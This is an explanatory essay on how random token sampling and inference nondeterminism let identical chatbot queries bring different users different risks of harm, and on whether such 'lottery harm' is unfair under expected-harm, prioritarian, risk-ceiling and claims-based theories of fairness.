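# When the same question brings different users different risks: chance, fairness and accountability in AI answers

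## How the same question can bring two users different risks

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes an answer one small piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random. Two people who ask the same chatbot the same question therefore tend to get different answers. Usually only the wording differs, but occasionally one person gets sound advice and the other gets something dangerous, such as a wrong dose of medicine. That difference may be a wrong in itself, or only the total amount of harm may matter. Which view is right is partly a moral question, but it also depends on how the random choice works.

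### From a question to an answer

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with a toy case, a customer-service program that has read the words "refund order please" and has four possible next tokens. The model first computes a score for each. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question back 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

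pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The same four scores give quite different odds as T changes:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask back | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

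The software then chooses the next token by a random draw, called sampling. It lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. It adds this token to the text, computes new scores for the next one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before drawing, for instance by keeping only the 50 most likely.

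In the toy case, a denial comes up about once in 13 draws at temperature 2 and less than once in a thousand at 0.5. A low temperature can still be unsafe, because it favours the token with the highest score, which may be a bad one.

Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so one early draw can change the rest of the answer. A single token can also make an answer dangerous by itself, such as a wrong number in an answer about a child's medicine.

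Random answers are not necessarily spread evenly, either. Žatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six current models for six random numbers between 1 and 49, 200 times each and each time in a new chat. There are nearly 14 million possible combinations, so the chance of any combination appearing twice in 200 fair draws is about one in 700. GPT-5.6 Luna returned only 8 different combinations, one of them 101 times. Replies stored on the companies' servers may explain some of this repetition, and Žatuchin did not rule that out. Still, the result fits the mechanism, which is a weighted draw with a few common outcomes and many rare ones.

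### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Even at temperature zero, when the software skips the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token, the same question often gets answers that aren't identical, because of rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

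A provider's servers process many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add up numbers. How busy the server is can therefore slightly change the scores. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, where the sentence gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the team rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

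A change this small can only alter a choice that was already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes, and found that those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly. Still, users can't see or choose how busy the server is, and its load has no bearing on their question, so it makes sense to count it as part of the random draw.

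Not everyone can choose temperature zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the setting.

### Query risk and lottery harm

Suppose two parents ask the same chatbot, in the same words, how much fever medicine to give a two-year-old. If in the long run one answer in a hundred names a dangerous dose, the *query risk* of that question is 1%. In general the query risk p(x) is the probability that one answer to query x is harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the same quantity for any behaviour one might worry about, under the name "elicitation probability". In symbols, with the behaviour set to "harmful":

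p(x) = E[H(o)]

where o is an answer drawn from all those the model might give to x, H(o) is 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and E stands for the average over the draws.

A single answer cannot show a query's average risk. It is either harmful or not, so it can only suggest a risk of 0 or 1. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes this point against testing a model only on its most likely answer. Listing every possible answer is infeasible, since Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a reply of just 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Researchers can instead send the query many times and count the harmful replies. Jones and colleagues did this and found many queries with a risk above zero but below 1%, including some that the models usually refused but occasionally answered with usable instructions.

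Ordinary users get one answer and, as *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out, tend to draw general conclusions from it. A parent who asks about a child's medicine and gets the right dose has no reason to suspect that another parent got a different one. To see the rare replies, one researcher interviewed for the paper had recruited her husband and a graduate student to type prompts into ChatGPT by hand, hundreds of times.

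*Lottery harm* is harm to one user but not to another who sent the same query to the same system, when only the random draw of the answer differed. It can arise only when the query risk is strictly between 0 and 1. If the chatbot gave every parent the dangerous dose, the harm would be far greater, but it would not be lottery harm, because chance would not determine which parents received that dose.

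"Lottery harm" is a working name. The literature uses terms such as inconsistency, arbitrariness or random failure, which mostly describe how the system behaves. For example, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) uses "inconsistent" for models that refuse a request in one run and comply in another, so that a prompt that looked safe in one test may bring a harmful answer in the next. "Lottery harm" describes the effect on two users, one of whom is worse off than the other.

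### When something other than chance differs

Real pairs of users rarely match as closely as the two parents do, and some differences between their answers have identifiable causes. The most obvious is wording. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial firms in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, education, income and home region. The models were told to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had altered a fact that mattered, but decisions still differed among those that passed a check for such changes.

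Priest uses "arbitrariness" for any instability under changes that should not matter, including rewording, reordering the options and plain repetition. Lottery harm covers only repetition. Priest also distinguishes arbitrariness from systematic effects of how a person writes. For instance, better-educated writing styles got slightly more generous remedies on average, which is a bias rather than chance.

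To tell whether a change in wording affected a model's answer, a tester first has to measure how often the answer changes by chance. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this. The researchers gave each of four models the same moral dilemmas repeatedly and measured how often the verdict changed. They then used that rate as a baseline for interpreting the changes they saw after altering the text.

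Even identically worded questions may reach the model as different inputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe answers that draw on a user's saved memories, custom instructions and local time. When these differ, the model computes different scores from the first token of its answer on.

The two users may also get different models. OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default on the free plan, while subscribers can have GPT-6. A subscriber who reaches a usage limit may continue on another model. Some switching depends on the subject. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in 2025 the company began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models better suited to them.

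The risk can also depend on the date a user asks. In January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long one of its models spent on answers at the "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level on 4 February. Someone who asked in the second half of January got less computation than someone who chose the same setting in the first week of the year. Companies can also replace a model with a new version without changing its name or telling anyone.

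All these causes can change the query risk. A free user and a subscriber who type the same question might face risks of, say, 3% and 1% before either reads an answer. The two parents, by contrast, face the same p(x), and only their outcomes differ. A company that introduces a new version gradually may pick the first accounts at random, in which case luck decides who faces which risk. But those users are on different systems, and the company can know which system each user is on.

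### Before and after the draw

Whether the two parents are equal depends on when their case is judged. Judged *ex ante*, by their chances before the chatbot answers, they are equal, because each has a 1% chance of reading a dangerous dose and neither has a complaint that the other lacks. Once the chatbot has answered, one parent sees the wrong dose and the other sees the right one, so they are unequal when judged *ex post*, by who was actually harmed. The free user and the subscriber are already unequal *ex ante*, even if neither is harmed.

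Two imaginary systems show the contrast at its most extreme. Each receives 100 different questions, and 1,000 users ask each question, so each system gives 100,000 answers. All harmful answers are equally serious, and each answer is drawn independently.

System A always fails on one of the questions and never on the other 99. It gives exactly 1,000 harmful answers, all to the people who asked that one question.

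System B fails 1% of the time on every question, so it also gives about 1,000 harmful answers. In roughly 95 runs out of 100, the total would be between 940 and 1,060. About 10 of the thousand users who ask each question get a harmful answer, and which users get one is random.

All of the harm in B is lottery harm, and none of the harm in A is, since any two people who asked A the same question fared the same. Ex ante, every user of B has a 1% risk, while A exposes 1,000 people to certain harm and 99,000 to none. Someone who does not yet know which of the 100 questions they will need to ask has a 1% risk under either system, so the ex ante judgement depends on how early one makes it. Ex post, the number of victims is about the same, but only the victims in A have something in common. If the bad question concerns a rare illness, the people who have that illness bear all of the harm.

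Actual systems fall somewhere between the two, with some questions much riskier than others and some luck in most of them.

Whether one of these systems is worse than the other depends on the standard used to judge them. If only total expected harm counts, neither is worse, because the totals are equal. If fairness means an equal chance of harm, B is better, since it exposes everybody to the same 1% risk. If the same question should get the same answer, B is worse, because on every question it gives about 10 people a harmful answer and the other 990 a safe one. If each injured user has a claim of their own, about 1,000 people have one under either system, and the fact that everyone in B had an equal chance of harm beforehand doesn't cancel those claims.

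## The view that total expected harm is what counts

On the simplest of these standards, the two parents' unequal luck is not wrong in itself. A dangerous dose is as bad for one child as for another, so a developer should minimize total harm but has no duty to spread it in any particular way.

### Adding up the harm

Suppose that n(x) people send query x in a year, that each answer is harmful with probability p(x), and that a harmful answer does damage of severity s(x). The expected harm of the whole system is

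expected harm = Σₓ n(x) · p(x) · s(x)

where Σₓ means adding up over every query the system receives. If all harmful answers are equally serious, one can set s(x) to 1, and the sum is then the average number of harmful answers to expect.

When enough people ask, a company has to expect an injury even if the risk is too small for any single user to have reason to worry. A system that answers a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk of harm, should on average give one harmful answer. If the risks are independent, the chance that all million answers are safe is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

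The case for judging a system by total expected harm alone starts with the people who get hurt. A child who gets the wrong dose from an answer that fails once in a million is as ill as a child who gets it from an answer that fails every time. It also doesn't matter which parent received the bad answer, because the random number that produced it has nothing to do with who is asking, and the outcome would be no better if a different parent had received it.

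Comparing total expected harm also shows where effort would prevent the most injuries. A safety team might have time for only one of two repairs. The first would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% on a question that a million people ask, preventing 1,000 injuries. The second would cut the risk from 20% to zero on a question that only 500 people ask, preventing 100. If the team chooses the second because 20% looks alarming, 900 more people get hurt, and it is hard to see how the team could justify that to them. Developers often publish an average failure rate over a set of test questions, but that figure can't guide this choice because it leaves out how many people ask each question.

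Adding up expected harm requires a judgment about how serious each injury is and whether the same injury counts equally for everybody. American regulators have had to make this judgment for deaths. They put a price on small reductions in the risk of dying, based on what people will pay for them, and call it the "value of a statistical life". Richer people will pay more, but *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2023) explains that agencies usually apply one average figure to everyone. In a 2003 analysis of air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried lowering this figure by 37% for people aged 65 and over because they had fewer years left to live, but it dropped the idea after a public outcry.

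### Harsanyi's theorem

It is not obvious that harms should be added rather than combined in some other way. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, told his readers to sum up the good and bad effects on each person but, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, never justified the summing. The economist John Harsanyi supplied an argument in 1955. It concerns a fixed group of people and a choice between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the form Greaves gives, the theorem has three assumptions:

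1. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante* Pareto principle.

A ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory if one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that prospects with a higher probability-weighted average utility rank higher. Four axioms guarantee this. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects and contain no cycles. No outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. Mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two options must not change which ranks higher.

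From these assumptions it follows that some choice of utility numbers uᵢ for each person i makes the overall value of a prospect a plain sum:

V = Σᵢ E[uᵢ]

Harsanyi's 1955 version required only that two prospects be equally good overall when they are equally good for everyone, and it yielded a weighted sum in which some weights might be negative. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses the stronger Pareto principle and adds a requirement of impartiality, which says that swapping two people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This puts everyone's well-being on the same scale.

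Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem by dividing fruit between two people, but the central step also works with the two parents. Imagine a coin toss in which heads gives both parents the dangerous answer and tails gives it to neither. Now imagine a different toss, in which heads gives it to the first parent only and tails to the second only. Each parent has a 50% risk in both cases. Neither toss is better for anyone, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Since the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory,

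½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(first only) + ½V(second only)

Setting V(neither) to zero gives V(both) = V(first only) + V(second only), so the badness of two injuries is the sum of the badness of each. If the injuries are equally serious, impartiality makes the two terms on the right equal, so two such injuries are exactly twice as bad as one.

This is why Systems A and B are equally bad on this view, although A always fails on one question and B fails 1% of the time on all 100. Replacing A with B lowers the risk from 100% to 1% for the 1,000 people who ask the question A fails on, which removes 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 expected injuries. It also raises the risk from zero to 1% for the other 99,000 people, which adds 99,000 × 0.01 = 990 expected injuries, so the total stays the same.

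The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up utilities, which are derived from preferences between gambles and may not be the same thing as well-being. If a 1% chance of a grave injury is as bad for someone as the certainty of a minor one, the grave injury counts as 100 times worse, but that ratio may reflect a sensible dislike of risk as well as the size of the injury. Greaves replies that before decision theory existed, "well-being" had no settled scale on which one loss could be 100 times another, so Harsanyi was entitled to propose one. The dispute makes no difference for A and B, because all the harmful answers are equally serious, but it matters a good deal when harms differ in seriousness, such as when someone has to weigh one wrong dose against a thousand bad recipes.

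One might also doubt, in the case of the coin tosses, that an even chance of two injuries or none is no worse than one certain injury. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly, and who can travel together or split up among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each member's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together nearly removes the risk that some of them will have to mourn the others. The sum of expected harm can account for this if it includes grief as a further harm. The more common worry is the opposite, that many deaths at once are worse than the same number spread out. Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this worry conflicts with a preference for equal risks. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 survey results on such choices, and in 13 of them people preferred the gamble with the larger possible disaster.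 Only three went clearly against it. The questions were hypothetical, and in some studies the answer changed with the wording, so the results are weak evidence for any rule, though they make it harder to claim that the sum conflicts with a common conviction about clustered deaths.

### Who bears the risk

A more serious objection is that total expected harm ignores who bears the risk. In *Risk Equity*, the legal scholar Adler (2008) raises this objection to American regulation. A presidential order requires agencies to maximise net benefits and lists "equity" among those benefits, but a test of net benefits doesn't measure how they are distributed, and the order gives no method for adding equity to it.

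In System A, people with one rare illness might bear all the harm, and the total would be the same if it fell on anyone else. Rules that protect disadvantaged groups may not help people with the illness, who could fall outside those groups. A separate American order, for example, directs agencies to look for disproportionate effects on minority and low-income populations. Adler objects that it leaves out everyone else, such as a person with a lung disease who is neither poor nor from a minority.

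The severity term can account for part of the complaint. If a wrong answer does more physical damage to someone who is already ill, s(x) is higher for that question. But the sum leaves out the idea that the same loss matters more when it falls on a person who has less to begin with.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. It still adds up well-being across people, but first applies a function g to each person's well-being, and g rises more and more slowly as well-being increases. If g is the square root, for instance, raising someone from 0 to 1 counts for more than twice as much as raising someone from 1 to 2.

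When outcomes depend on chance, we can apply g before or after the draw. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares the two approaches. *Ex ante* prioritarianism applies g to each person's expected well-being and adds the results, Σᵢ g(E[uᵢ]). *Ex post* prioritarianism applies g to each person's actual well-being under each possible draw, adds the results, and averages the totals over the draws, E[Σᵢ g(uᵢ)].

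Suppose a user's well-being is 1 after a safe answer and 0 after a harmful one, and g is the square root function. A higher score is better.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Extra weight after the draw | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Extra weight before the draw | 99,000 | 99,499 |

After the draw, each system has about 1,000 people at 0 and the rest at 1, so the extra weight makes no difference. Before the draw, everyone in B can expect 0.99, while 1,000 people in A can expect 0, so B ranks higher. Adler and colleagues prove the same pattern for the risk of death among equally wealthy people: the *ex ante* version favours equalising risks, while the plain sum and the basic *ex post* version are indifferent. Cost-benefit analysis, a form of which also appears in product liability cases, favours equalising risks too in their model. This is because people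 who will probably die anyway have less use for their money, so they will pay more for a given cut in their risk.

The *ex ante* rule allows more people to be harmed for the sake of equal chances. With the square root, B would still beat A if its risk rose to 1.9% on every question. About 1,900 people would then get harmful answers instead of 1,000, and their chances would be equal only until the answers appeared. A less curved g would allow fewer extra harmful answers, but any g of this kind allows some.

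The *ex post* rule avoids that result, and it does respond to the rare illness. Suppose people with the illness start at 0.5 and everyone else starts at 1, and a harmful answer lowers the level of anyone it injures by 0.3. Under the square root, an injury to an ill person counts about 1.6 times as much as one to anyone else. This makes A worse than B, because all of A's victims were already badly off.

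But the *ex post* rule has a problem too. Suppose a cautious chatbot gives everyone an answer worth 4, and a bolder one gives each user an even chance of 9 or 0. The bolder one is worth 4.5 on average to every user. But the rule compares average square roots, which are 2 for the cautious chatbot and 1.5 for the bolder one, so it ranks the cautious one higher. If a gamble is good for a person whenever it raises their expected well-being, the rule has ranked the option that is better for everyone lower, which violates Harsanyi's third assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe how a prioritarian can avoid this by saying that people ought to be cautious about their own well-being too, in which case the gamble is not better for each user.

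### A ceiling on each person's risk

Another amendment still counts total expected harm but also limits the risk that any one person may bear. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has worked this way for decades. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes three criteria that regulators use and a weakness of each.

An *equity* criterion gives everyone a right to a minimum level of protection, usually by setting a maximum risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. In practice, it may lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. A *utility* criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents, and by itself sets no upper limit on anybody's risk. A *technology* criterion requires the best available controls whatever the circumstances. Applied everywhere, it would require furniture factories to be as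 clean as medicine factories.

HSE combines them in three bands. For workers, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is generally unacceptable. For members of the public on whom others impose the risk, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for either group. In between, companies must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which depends mostly on costs and benefits. Above the limit, costs and benefits have little influence, and HSE's guidance for major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, calls for action "almost irrespective of cost".

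These figures are guidelines, and HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit for workers. HSE also sets a limit for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site should have a chance of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

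Nobody has agreed on such a ceiling for chatbots, but Systems A and B show how one would work. Suppose each developer does just enough to bring every question under that ceiling.

| Ceiling on query risk | Harmful answers from A | Harmful answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 500 |

A 5% ceiling rules out A but allows B. Once A's developer has fixed the answers to the one bad question, A is 20 times safer than B. With a 0.5% ceiling, both systems break the rule, but B's developer has to improve the answers to all 100 questions. The ceiling also doesn't abolish lottery harm, since A's remaining 50 injuries all depend on the draw, while none of the original 1,000 did.

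A ceiling on query risk also applies to a single question, whereas HSE's limits apply to a person's risk over a year. Someone who asks a chatbot 1,000 medical questions a year, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal answer, runs a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, ten times HSE's limit for the public. To stay within that limit, their average risk per question could be no more than about 1 in 10 million.

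### Viscusi's reply

The economist Kip Viscusi has argued for decades that limits on individual risk can lead to more deaths. His main example is Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, which he studied with James Hamilton in the book *Calculating Risks*. Price Fishback, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, compares two sites to illustrate the problem. At one, 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting cancer. At the other, 40,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Cleaning up either site costs $200 million, and there is money for only one. The programme's rules give priority to the first site because individual risk is higher there, but cleaning it up would prevent about one cancer, compared with about four at the second.

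A developer faces the same choice, with questions in place of sites and engineers' time in place of money. Under a ceiling of 1 in 2,000, the team would have to start by repairing the question that 1,000 people ask, and about three more people would be hurt than without the ceiling.

Some of the waste Hamilton and Viscusi found came from protecting hypothetical residents. Nobody lived within range of many of the sites, but the EPA counted people who might move there one day. It also used maximum risks instead of average ones. A developer who set a ceiling on every question a chatbot could conceivably receive would be likely to make the same mistake. The expected-harm sum avoids it because a question that nobody asks has n(x) = 0 and contributes nothing. The developer still has to estimate n(x), and a question that nobody asks this year may be common next year.

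In an article also called *Risk Equity*, Viscusi (2000) argues instead that fairness means equalising what regulators spend to save a life in each area, even if levels of risk then differ. If one programme spends $100 million per life saved and another $5 million, moving money from the first to the second saves more people without counting anyone's life for less. A very expensive rule may cause more deaths than it prevents, because the people who pay for it have less to spend on their own health. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) estimates that this happens above roughly $99 million per life saved, with a range from $75 million to $123 million.

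That figure depends heavily on the method. Estimates based directly on the link between income and death rates range from $8 million to $26 million, which Broughel and Viscusi think is too low. A 2016 study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect of wealth on adult mortality. The argument from Superfund works without the turning point, but only if the money goes somewhere better. As Fishback concedes in his review for the Independent Institute, nothing guarantees that savings from one programme will pay for safety in another. A company that drops a costly repair for a rare question may keep the money.

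HSE's approach escapes some of this criticism, because its upper limits seldom apply and costs still count below them. Viscusi's own position also leaves room for the worse off, since he and Kniesner would let the government value risk reductions for disadvantaged people more highly, provided that every agency uses the same extra weight and publishes the resulting loss of efficiency. For a chatbot, that would mean a larger s(x) for some users. If a developer counted an injury to someone with a rare illness as 1.5 injuries, it would fix the answers to a question that hurts 100 such people before those to one that hurts 140 others, and it would be clear that this priority left 40 more people hurt.

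## The view that an equal chance of harm is fair

Systems A and B are equally bad if only total expected harm counts. Many people would still call B fairer, because it gives each of its 100,000 users a 99% chance of a safe answer, while A leaves 1,000 people with no chance of one. On this view, the parent who reads the wrong dose has had bad luck but has no complaint of unfairness, because the other parent ran the same risk.

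The clearest cases hold the number of deaths fixed. In *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008) imagine a country of 100 people, half of them in each of two cities. Each city has a 10% chance of being destroyed by a hurricane that kills everyone there. The government can spend its emergency budget on one city, which removes that city's risk, or split the money, which halves the risk in both. Either way, there is a 10% chance that 50 people die and a 90% chance that nobody does. But if the government splits the money, everybody has a 5% risk, instead of half the country having a 10% risk and the other half none. Gajdos and colleagues prefer splitting on grounds of equity, and since it causes no extra deaths, it is hard to see a reason to protect only one city.

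### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind against Harsanyi's argument for adding up well-being. He challenged its assumption that the overall ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the problem is that this assumption makes any lottery between two equally good options exactly as good as either.

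Suppose that one of the two parents must get the dangerous answer. It is no worse for the first parent to get it than for the second, so V(first only) = V(second only), and the value of tossing a coin is

½V(first only) + ½V(second only) = V(first only)

Tossing the coin is therefore no better than giving the dangerous answer to the first parent. Diamond thought this conclusion conflicted with people's sense of justice, because only the toss gives the first parent a chance of avoiding it.

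If Diamond is right, the proof that harms add up fails, because its central step relies on the assumption he rejects. *Ex ante* prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people with poor prospects, also ranks the toss above the direct choice. If we take the square root of each person's prospects and add the results, the direct choice scores √0 + √1 = 1 and the toss scores √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41.

A defender of Harsanyi can answer that "injured after a fair toss" and "injured without one" are different outcomes. If the first is less bad, preferring the toss is consistent with expected utility theory. But the severity of a wrong dose would then depend on the chances other users had, as well as on what the dose did to the child.

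Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness*, summarises Harsanyi's blunter answer that a lottery doesn't produce an equal allocation, because one person ends up with everything and the other with nothing. That is true, but Diamond claimed only that a chance counts for something. Segal also quotes Clytemnestra's complaint, from Greek tragedy, that the men of Argos should have drawn lots to decide whose daughter would die so that they could sail to Troy. Her daughter would then have faced the same risk as anyone else's.

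### Broome on claims

The philosopher John Broome has tried to explain why a lottery is fair in terms of claims. A person has a claim to a good if others owe it to that person in particular, as parents owe attention to their own children. Broome takes fairness to mean satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get equal treatment. Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so if everyone with an equal claim gets the same amount, the treatment is perfectly fair, even if that amount is nothing.

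Piller argues that a lottery is only second best in fairness, a consequence he thinks most commentators have missed. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair, though a terrible waste. Giving it to one of them outright is unfair in two ways, because the patients have neither equal chances nor equal outcomes. A lottery gives them equal chances but leaves unequal outcomes. Broome accepts the lottery because claims also create a separate duty to satisfy them, which can outweigh the loss of fairness.

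Other philosophers dispute how these parts fit together. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, objects to Broome's idea that fairness doesn't itself require anyone to satisfy the claims. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that equal chances matter only after fairness in outcome, so they could break a tie between equally fair outcomes but could never make up for a less fair one.

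Another theory treats a lottery as a way of dividing something that can't be cut up, so that each patient gets half a kidney in the form of a 50% chance. Piller objects that when two people halve a cake, nothing is left over, but after this division there is still a whole kidney, and one patient gets all of it. This matters for the injured parent, who received everything the developer owed if that was only a 99% chance of a safe answer. On Broome's account, however, the parent had a claim to the safe answer itself and didn't get it.

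Suppose that all users have equally strong claims to a safe answer. If we compare all 100,000 users, B is fairer, because A gives some of them no chance of a safe answer. But if we compare only people who asked the same question, A is fairer, because only A treats them all alike. The case for B therefore depends on comparing people who ask different questions. That comparison seems right when a developer is deciding how to divide its safety work among those questions, but less obviously right when two parents compare their answers.

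### Lotteries in machine learning

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to programs that rank people for jobs, medical treatment or public benefits. Normally such a program gives the available places to the people at the top of the ranking. Jain and colleagues set two conditions for a fair allocation: people with stronger claims should have better chances, and stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones. The usual method breaks the second condition, because everyone below the cut-off has no chance. A lottery with equal odds breaks the first whenever claims differ. One that satisfies both gives person i a chance of

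cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ

where cᵢ is the strength of that person's claim. If two patients' claims to a kidney are 0.51 and 0.49, their chances are 51% and 49%.

This formula gives strange results when claims are very unequal. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines one person who needs a medicine to survive and another who needs it to save a little finger. Giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the medicine seems wrong. Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, since a lottery would be less fair than meeting the stronger claim. Jain and colleagues deal with the problem by giving some places directly to the strongest claimants and holding the lottery only among people near the cut-off.

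They also argue from the mistakes programs make, and this argument applies more easily to chatbots. A fixed ranking that underrates someone will do so every time, and if many organisations use the same program, they will all turn that person away. Suppose three employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If all three follow one ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview anywhere. If each employer holds a separate lottery with equal odds, the figure is 0.75³, or about 42%.

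Lotteries of this kind do not necessarily reduce accuracy much. Jain and colleagues tested one on Swiss data about who would remain unemployed for at least a year. For one type of model, they allocated 32% of the places on a hypothetical assistance programme by lottery, giving better odds to people whom more versions of the model had ranked near the top. The share of places going to people who did stay unemployed that long fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

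A fixed fault in a popular chatbot is like the single ranking. Someone with the rare illness who asks System A three separate times gets three harmful answers. With System B, the chance of getting three harmful answers is one in a million.

However, Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials from their case for lotteries, because a court must judge each defendant separately and not in comparison with others. They also think the ordinary inconsistency of human judges cannot replace a planned lottery, since prejudice may steer bad outcomes towards the same groups. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, similarly gives a reason to prefer a deliberate lottery to a "natural" one that may be biased. A chatbot's draw partly meets this standard, because the random number does not depend on who is asking. But the odds come from the model's scores, and nobody has set them to match the strength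 of anyone's claim.

### Similar people, similar chances

Computer scientists have a definition of fairness that fits equal chances even more closely. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a program that assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x), and then draws an outcome from it. They assume a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the purpose at hand, running from 0 to 1. The program is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

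D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two distributions. If an answer can only be harmful or safe, D is simply the gap between the two query risks, and the rule becomes

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

If the measure compares users only by what they ask, the distance between two parents who send the same question is zero. The rule then requires them to have the same query risk. They always do, so lottery harm between them is fair by definition.

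The rule also limits how much the risk can differ between similar questions. Suppose experts put the distance between asking about a two-year-old's dose and a three-year-old's at 0.02. The two risks may then differ by at most two percentage points. System A breaks the rule if either question is its one bad question, since the risks are then 100% and 0%. System B satisfies the rule whatever the distances are.

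A chatbot that gives every parent the dangerous dose also passes the test set by Dwork and colleagues. They note that a program can always pass by assigning everybody the same distribution, so they look for the most useful program that passes. Their rule limits how harm may be spread but not the total, which has to be judged some other way. Someone also has to set the distances between cases. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to do this in public and open to challenge, and they count justifying the measure among the hardest parts of their approach. For a chatbot, the measure would have to cover any two questions that people might ask.

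Randomness can help a program meet the rule that similar people should be treated similarly. A bank that lends to everyone with a credit score of 600 and refuses everyone with 599 treats two nearly identical people in opposite ways. If the probability of a loan rises gradually with the score, the two have similar chances of getting one. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that when people can change their applications to suit the program, in some settings no fixed threshold is individually fair, but a suitably randomised one can be.

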